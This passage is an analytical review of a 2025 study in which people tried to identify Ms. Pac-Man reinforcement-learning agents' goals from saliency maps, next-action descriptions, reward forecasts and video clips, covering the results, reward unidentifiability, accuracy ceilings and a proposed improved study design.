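| Eat Dots | 41% / 11% | 31% / 26% | 25% / 29% | 26% / 29% |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 69% / 28% | 32% / 25% | 18% / 14% | 21% / 28% |
| Survive | 58% / 13% | 26% / 27% | 46% / 33% | 27% / 27% |
| Lose a Life | 45% / 10% | 50% / 8% | 26% / 20% | 16% / 20% |

For OAD and Survive, the difference is 13 percentage points, compared with 21 if the 46% is measured against the 25% expected from guessing. The 13-point difference may be real (p = 0.016), but Survive is the most favourable of the four goals, and the result would not be significant after correcting for testing all four. The other differences for OAD are small, and the one for Eat Dots is negative. None of SARFA's differences is much above zero.

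People using OAD chose Survive in 144 of 400 answers, compared with 107 of 400 for people using SARFA. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots, and say that this needs more research. A general preference for Survive should have appeared with the saliency maps too, so something about reading a bare direction seems to have encouraged that answer. People were more generally reluctant to choose Lose a Life, which received fewer than 100 of the 400 answers with every method, including DSE.

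DSE is the only method that helped with every goal, by 30 to 45 percentage points. The mistakes participants made with it are understandable. They labelled the Eat Dots agent as pills-and-ghosts slightly more often than they labelled it correctly (46 answers against 41), and an agent eating dots along a corridor may well reach a pill during the video. They also mistook the Lose a Life agent for a pills-and-ghosts agent 28 times, perhaps because both run towards ghosts.

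### What people read from the reward forecasts

Participants gave 140 correct answers with TRD Summarisation, clearly more than the 100 expected from guessing. But 51 of those answers were for Lose a Life, the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus sign.

The sign also helps with the other goals, because a chart of positive rewards rules out Lose a Life. Across the three positive goals, participants chose Lose a Life in only 24 of 299 answers. They got 89 of the remaining 275 right, or 32%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three goals. So the sign can account for the entire gain, and there is no evidence that participants used the timing or size of the rewards.

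Towers and colleagues also attribute the Lose a Life result to the sign, and think recognising the other goals took more attention and more knowledge of the reward functions. Participants' comments support this. One did not understand how the graph related to the game, and another had no idea how to read the charts. But some of the charts may have been ambiguous even for an expert. People mistook the Survive agent for an Eat Dots agent 42 times and named it correctly only 27 times, as one would expect if blurred forecasts of frequent dots looked like a steady reward for staying alive.

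DSE did much better on the same check. With the Lose a Life agent and every "Lose a Life" answer excluded, 62% of the remaining answers were right, so the videos helped people tell apart three goals that a normal player might have.

### Time spent on each question

Participants didn't become more accurate during the survey, which is unsurprising because nobody told them whether their answers were correct. They got 31.7% of first questions and 30.7% of last questions right. Their average time per question fell from over 30 seconds on the first to around 15 on the last, though it rose briefly whenever a new method appeared.

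The weak evidence that slower answers were more often right with OAD (p = 0.029, in one of four tests) comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Towers and colleagues found a gap of 0.158 between the response-time distributions for right and wrong answers. At some response time, then, the percentage of all wrong answers already given was about 16 points higher than the percentage of all right answers already given.

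The total time people took over the 16 questions had a correlation of 0.325 with their overall accuracy. Towers and colleagues describe this as weak and conclude that people who thought for longer were not significantly more accurate. With 100 participants, however, a correlation of this size has a p-value of about 0.001, so the relationship is probably real, although time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

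Some participants may have just clicked through the questions. Most participants spent between 3 and 6 minutes on the 16 questions, or about 11 to 23 seconds each, which is little time to study a maze, an explanation and four possible goals. Nearly everyone who took more than 8 minutes scored above 35%. Rushing may have lowered every method's score, but the same people got more than half of the DSE questions right in the same session.

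Knowing the game made no visible difference. People who said they understood Ms. Pac-Man well averaged 34.6%, and those who had played it once or twice averaged 35.6%. Experience with AI didn't help either (33.0% with, 36.2% without).

### Confidence and ratings

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-level scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". With OAD, they chose "Very Confident" 48 times and were right in 10 of those cases (20.8%). The next table combines the top two levels.

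| Method | Confident or very confident answers | Share of these that were right | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 271 | 57% | 117 |
| TRD Summarisation | 180 | 37% | 114 |
| OAD | 220 | 28% | 159 |
| SARFA | 188 | 24% | 143 |

Towers and colleagues call the participants highly overconfident. This seems fair for the two baselines, because people felt confident about roughly half of their answers but were right about as often as someone guessing. However, one person may use "Confident" for a hunch and another for near-certainty. Asking people for the probability that their answer was right would have measured overconfidence directly.

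The safer conclusion is that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy with both baselines. The figures don't really support the paper's claim that accuracy with OAD fell as confidence rose. Accuracy was nearly the same at the three middle confidence levels (28.6%, 28.7% and 29.7%). The apparent decline comes from the two extremes, and only 9 answers were "Very Unconfident". The difference between the 48 very confident answers and the rest could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

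With DSE, accuracy rose with confidence, as one would hope, from 31.2% for "Unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "Very Confident" ones. Four of the five "Very Unconfident" answers were also right, but five answers are too few to support a conclusion. People still made 117 confident mistakes with DSE, slightly more than with TRD Summarisation, because they felt confident much more often. A programmer who relied on these videos to debug an agent would be misled fairly often.

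Participants also rated each method as a whole on three questions, with 5 as the best score:

| Method | Confidence in their choices | Ease of identifying the goal | Help in understanding the goal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 | 53.0% |
| OAD | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 | 28.7% |
| SARFA | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 | 22.5% |
| TRD Summarisation | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 34.9% |

People liked the most accurate method best, but they put TRD Summarisation last on all three questions, even though it came second on accuracy. They were probably rating how hard its chart was to read. Someone can get the right answer from a minus sign in the chart without feeling that they understand the agent.

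The ratings for OAD are the most worrying. Of the 100 participants, 59 said that OAD helped them mostly or completely understand the agent's goal, and 59 said the same of DSE. Participants who gave these ratings were right about 30% of the time with OAD and 55% of the time with DSE. A researcher who had collected only these ratings would have concluded that a short sentence explains an agent's goal about as well as a video does.

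Ratings were not much better at showing which people had understood a given method. Among users of TRD Summarisation, the 13 who said they hadn't understood at all got 42% right, and the 34 who said they had mostly understood got 31%. These groups are too small to show that people who felt confused did better, but there is no sign that they did worse.

### The limits that the researchers name

Towers and colleagues list several changes they would make, including describing the survey and the explanations more clearly, because some participants were confused about what to do. The survey asked people to identify the agent's "strategy", but the right answer was its reward function, which can differ from its strategy. For example, an agent that eats an energy pill to escape a ghost is following a strategy of eating pills, but its goal may be to survive.

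They would also ask more questions. With only four per method, one or two lucky guesses can change a person's score a lot, so they propose five or six, or ten to twelve with only three methods. People answered the later questions quickly, which suggests that people would have had time for more. They regret not including attention checks after the opening questions, which would have helped identify people who were clicking through.

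They suggest training the agents with stronger algorithms, and for up to 200 million steps instead of 10 million, so that fewer moves look poor. This might make the agents' behaviour easier to recognise, but it could also produce clever moves whose purpose is harder to see.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few kinds of explanation. The study also used only one game and one agent per goal, so a quirk of a single training run could affect a quarter of the questions. Training three or four agents for each goal would show whether people recognise the goal or just one agent's habits.

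Towers and colleagues nevertheless argue that their results agree with two earlier Pac-Man studies, *GANterfactual-RL* and the one that combined policy summaries with reward decomposition, and that people in all three performed poorly despite high confidence. This overstates the agreement, because altered screens and reward decomposition improved people's answers in those studies, much as DSE did here.

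## Why a salient region or a next action leaves the goal open

Someone who sees a SARFA map or reads "the agent will move left" can fail to name the agent's goal for several reasons. The explanation may fit more than one goal. It may contain enough information to identify the goal, but in a form that people can't use. Or the agent may not behave as its goal suggests, so careful reasoning leads to the wrong answer. The 2025 Ms. Pac-Man study doesn't separate these causes, although each needs a different remedy.

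### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Ng and Russell with introducing the problem and explains why the answer is rarely unique. If every reward is zero, every way of playing is optimal. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The same moves may also be the best way to pursue two different goals.

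Small differences in the set-up determine whether two rewards are equivalent. The Survive and Lose a Life rewards differ by 1 at every step. If the game never ended, subtracting 1 per step would lower every Q-value by 100 (with $\gamma=0.99$) and leave the best action unchanged. But the episode ends when the agent dies, so the subtraction penalises a long life and reverses the agent's behaviour.

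In 1999 Ng and colleagues described a less obvious way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour, called potential-based reward shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and add its discounted change to the reward:

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When these extra terms are added up along an episode, almost all of them cancel, which leaves

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

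For example, let $\Phi$ be 10 in the upper half of the maze and 0 in the lower half. The agent then gets an extra 9.9 for entering the upper half, loses 0.1 for each step it stays there and loses 10 for leaving. This looks like a reward for going up, but it doesn't change the best moves, because it shifts every action's Q-value in a given state by the same amount.

A next-action description would therefore be identical for the two rewards. A SARFA map would also be identical, provided that on each blurred screen, too, the network's Q-values shift by the same amount for every action, because the softmax ignores such a shift. A TRD forecast would differ because it shows the rewards themselves.

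More data doesn't generally solve the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the reward can be recovered for some agents trained with entropy regularisation, which rewards them for keeping their choices somewhat random. If such agents pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, their actions determine the reward up to a constant. A DQN that always takes its top-rated action reveals less, because its moves don't show how close the other actions' ratings were.

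These results are a smaller problem for goal identification than they seem, because participants chose among only four rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that finding a unique reward is often unnecessary, since all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Someone debugging a Ms. Pac-Man agent doesn't need to know whether each dot was worth 1 or 2, but does need an explanation that distinguishes the four candidate goals, and an explanation based on a single screen may not do that.

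### The best possible score from one action

For next-action descriptions (OAD), it is possible to calculate how much information is missing. Suppose a reader knows exactly what each of the four agents would do on a given screen, and each agent is equally likely. If $n_a$ agents take action $a$, a reader who sees that action has a $1/n_a$ chance of picking the right one. With $d$ different actions among the four agents, the best possible accuracy is

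$$\sum_a\frac{n_a}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{n_a}=\frac{d}{4}$$

If all four agents move differently, the reader is always right. If two of them make the same move, the ceiling is 75%.

Towers compared the agents' best actions on the 20 screens and found a common one on nine of them, including five where it was common to the Eat Dots and Survive agents. The thesis doesn't give the number of agents that shared each action, so the overall ceiling depends on how one reads this:

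| Agents sharing an action on the nine screens | Different actions per screen | Ceiling over all 20 screens |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 3 | 71/80 = 89% |
| Two pairs of agents | 2 | 62/80 = 78% |
| All four agents | 1 | 53/80 = 66% |

The ceilings are calculations, not published results, and they assume four different actions on the other 11 screens. The top row seems the most natural reading. The researchers have released the agents' network weights, so anyone could run the agents on the 20 screens and check.

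On any of these interpretations, a perfectly informed reader would have beaten guessing by between 41 and 64 percentage points. People scored 28.7%, which beat guessing by only 3.7 points. Shared actions are therefore not the main reason that OAD failed.

Towers also considers whether shared actions explain why people chose Eat Dots and Survive so often, and concludes that they can't fully explain it. A reader who knew the policies but couldn't tell these two agents apart would still give the two goals half of all answers between them, or 200 out of 400. They received 255, so shared actions can't explain any of the 55 extra answers.

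The ceiling does overstate how well OAD could do in one respect, because it counts every joystick position as a different action, although several may have the same result in a corridor. A reader who thinks in terms of movement can only tell forwards from backwards there, which gives a ceiling of 50%. At a junction with three exits, the ceiling is 75%. If half the screens were corridors and half were such junctions, it would be about 63%, still more than twice what people achieved.

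SARFA's ceiling is close to 100% because four separately trained networks will almost never produce exactly the same map. Someone who had memorised all 80 maps could name the agent every time without understanding any of them, so the high ceiling is little evidence that the maps help people, who need information they can connect to a goal.

### A ghost the agent seeks or avoids

A bright ghost on a SARFA map shows that the ghost affects the agent's choice of action. It doesn't show whether the agent is running away from the ghost or towards it. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man can go left or right, and there is a ghost on the right. The numbers below are invented, with the Lose a Life agent's Q-values set to the negatives of the Survive agent's:

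| Agent | Q-values with the ghost (left, right) | Q-values without the ghost (left, right) | Move | Ghost's SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | Left | 0.55 |
| Lose a Life | −3, −1 | −3, −3 | Right | 0.55 |

For both agents, removing the ghost lowers the probability of the chosen move from 0.88 to 0.50. The two maps therefore mark the ghost equally brightly, even though one agent flees from it and the other chases it. The older squared-change formula also gives the ghost the same score, 2, for both agents.

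The signed object scores that Iyer and colleagues proposed can distinguish the two agents, but only if the researcher scores an appropriate action. For moving right, the ghost's score is −2 for the Survive agent and +2 for the Lose a Life agent. The Survive agent moves left, however, and its ghost score for that action is 0. A map that explains only the chosen move could therefore omit the ghost.

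Some participants noticed the ambiguity. One wasn't sure whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or objects that interested the agent. The answers are also consistent with this ambiguity, since people shown SARFA maps chose "Survive" and "Lose a Life" in nearly the same proportions for both of these agents. But they did no better at telling the other goals apart, so the ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

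Stating the action would resolve the ghost example, because an agent that moves towards a bright ghost is probably seeking it. An energy pill is harder to interpret, because a bright pill together with "the agent will move left" fits both the pills-and-ghosts agent and the Survive agent. These agents differ after eating the pill, when the pills-and-ghosts agent should hunt the blue ghosts and the Survive agent has no reason to. Neither baseline can show this difference, although a video can.

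People also have to know how an agent with each goal would play, and they can't learn that from a description of the reward. Someone who knows that an agent gets 1 point per dot still can't tell whether it will pass close to a ghost to eat three more dots. Someone who had watched all four agents for an hour might find a next-action description much more informative.

### Agents that learn another aim, and readers who expect sensible play

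The agents' occasional poor moves probably reduced accuracy, but they would have to be very common to explain scores near 25%. Suppose each of the four goals has a different ideal move on a certain screen, and each agent makes its ideal move 80% of the time. A reader who assumes ideal play would still identify the right goal 80% of the time.

More seriously, an agent may play competently but have learned an aim different from its reward. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, an example of *goal misgeneralisation*. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) reports a similar case, in which a maze agent kept heading for the top right corner even without an explicit goal there.

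Misgeneralisation has much the same source as the reader's problem. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour either goal. Similarly, if ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were usually near the middle of the maze during training, the Lose a Life agent might learn to go to the middle. On a screen where all the ghosts are in the corners, even a perfectly accurate explanation would then suggest that the agent is avoiding them. A participant who answered "Survive" would get no credit despite reasoning well.

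There is no evidence that this happened in the study, but most of the explanations concern screens from another agent's play, which makes odd behaviour more likely. These screens may show situations that the agent being explained rarely met in training. The released answers could be used to check this by comparing, for each method, the 100 answers about agents on their own screens with the 300 about agents on other agents' screens. If people did clearly better on the five screens from an agent's own play, unfamiliar situations may have been part of the problem.

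A researcher can also check the agents before involving any participants by scoring each one on all four reward functions. The Eat Dots agent should eat the most dots, and the Survive agent should live longest. If the Survive agent eats more dots than the Eat Dots agent, it would be understandable for participants to confuse the two.

A reader's answer also depends on how likely they thought each goal was beforehand. For example, a reader might give Lose a Life a 10% chance of being the goal and the other three 30% each, then see a move that is twice as likely under Lose a Life as under any other goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Lose a Life rises to only about 18%, while the others fall to about 27% each, so the reader still picks one of the others. With equal starting probabilities, Lose a Life would have risen to 40% and become the best answer. Telling participants that all four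 goals come up equally often might reduce this bias.

The same assumption makes mistakes hard to interpret. One participant who watched the DSE videos couldn't tell whether the agent meant to get eaten or was just bad at avoiding ghosts. A better-trained agent would help. A longer video would too, because an agent that keeps running into ghosts is unlikely to be doing so by accident.

### A test that could separate the causes

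An improved study could show everyone the same screens and divide participants into six groups:

| Group | What people see besides the screen | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | Measures what people answer from the screen and habit |
| Action | The next-action description | Tests whether the bare action helps |
| Map | The SARFA map | Tests whether the map helps by itself |
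| Action and map | Both | Tests whether people can use the map once they know the action |
| Ordinary play | A random clip of the agent playing | Tests whether watching the agent is enough |
| DSE | A clip that starts from a similar earlier screen | Tests whether choosing a similar moment adds anything |

If it matters that a saliency map doesn't show whether the agent is seeking or avoiding the highlighted region, the map should help people much more when they also know the action. If people shown both the map and the action do no better than people shown only the action, the map's information about this move isn't useful for naming the goal, at least for these readers.

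The ordinary-play group is necessary because people who saw DSE videos may have recognised the goal just from watching the agent play for a while. If random clips work equally well, searching for a similar screen contributes nothing to this task. The clips should be equally long in both groups.

People should also see several screens from the same agent before each judgement. Research on goal recognition normally starts from a sequence of observations, because one observation often fits several goals. If the Eat Dots and Survive agents take the same action on five of 20 screens, there is a 25% chance that a randomly chosen screen won't distinguish them. With four randomly chosen screens, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

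Showing people more screens won't help if they can't use any of them to identify the goal. Suppose people shown one screen pick the right goal 40% of the time and each of three wrong goals 20% of the time. If they judge five screens independently and go with their most common answer, they will be right about 51% of the time. Someone who guesses at random among the four goals will still be right only 25% of the time. A study that varied the number of screens could therefore detect small amounts of usable information that would be missed with a single screen.

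Testing expert readers would show how much accuracy depends on knowing the agents' policies. A table caption in Towers's thesis mentions an expert user, but the table gives accuracy only for the 100 participants. An expert could be anyone who has watched labelled recordings of all four agents and practised with feedback. If OAD greatly improved accuracy after this training, that would suggest that ordinary participants lacked knowledge of the policies and that the OAD sentence was informative enough.

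A researcher could estimate how much information about the goal is present by training a computer program to name the goal from the same screens and explanations. The program should be tested on new agents trained separately for the same four goals, because with only one agent per goal it could learn to recognise quirks of particular networks. If the program does well where trained people fail, the explanation contains information about the goal in a form that people can't use. If the program also fails, the information may be missing, although a better program might still find it.

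### How many answers the test would need

With the study's 400 answers per method, a method whose true accuracy was 30% would have had only about a 63% chance of being significantly better than the known guessing rate of 25%. Comparing a method with a no-explanation group takes more answers, because the accuracy of both groups is uncertain. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of answers per group is approximately

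$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1=0.25$ for no explanation and $p_2=0.30$ for the explanation, this gives $7.84\times0.3975/0.0025$, or about 1,250 answers per group.

One person's answers are not fully independent. If each person makes ten judgements and the correlation between the same person's answers is 0.05 (an assumed value), the researcher needs to multiply the total by $1+9\times0.05=1.45$. The table assumes that people given no explanation are right 25% of the time.

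| Accuracy with the explanation | Independent answers per group | People per group, ten judgements each |
|---|---|---|
| 28.7% (OAD's result) | 2,246 | 326 |
| 30% | 1,247 | 181 |
| 35% | 326 | 48 |
| 53% (DSE's result) | 44 | 7 |

A large effect like DSE's is easy to detect, but confirming one as small as OAD's would take hundreds of people per group. Six groups of 181 would be 1,086 people. At the £5 each that Towers and colleagues paid, participant payments alone would come to £5,430, and longer sessions would cost more. Comparing many pairs of groups would also require a stricter significance level and therefore more people.

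A sensible first study would use fewer groups and look for a ten-point difference. An explanation that improves accuracy from 25% to 28.7% is of little use to someone debugging an agent, even if the improvement is real. The study would still need many more than 20 screens, since adding participants can't make up for an unrepresentative set of screens.

### Whether saliency maps should have to reveal goals

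A defender of SARFA could reply that the test was unfair because Puri and colleagues designed the method to explain one move. Asking people to name a goal from a SARFA map would then be like asking them to name a driver's destination from a photograph of what the driver was looking at.

This is a good defence of the method. A map of the agent's value estimate, which keeps the changes that SARFA discards, might be a fairer baseline for goal identification, though it would have the same difficulty distinguishing ghosts the agent seeks from ghosts it avoids. A low score for SARFA on this task doesn't show that its maps are wrong about which regions influenced the move.

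The defence is weaker for the way researchers use saliency maps in practice. Atrey and colleagues' survey of published claims includes one that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and acted to prepare for a new race. This claim attributes a purpose to the agent, which goes well beyond identifying the pixels that influenced one move. Researchers who make such claims have more information than the participants did, since they can watch the agent play, but the map is just as ambiguous for them.

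It is reasonable to expect a map to help people narrow down the possible goals when they also know the action and have seen some play. The combined action-and-map group would test this, as would adding maps to the clips for half of the ordinary-play group. If the maps still made no difference, their defenders could fairly say that maps are for checking what influenced a particular move, but they would have to stop using maps as evidence of what the agent is trying to achieve.
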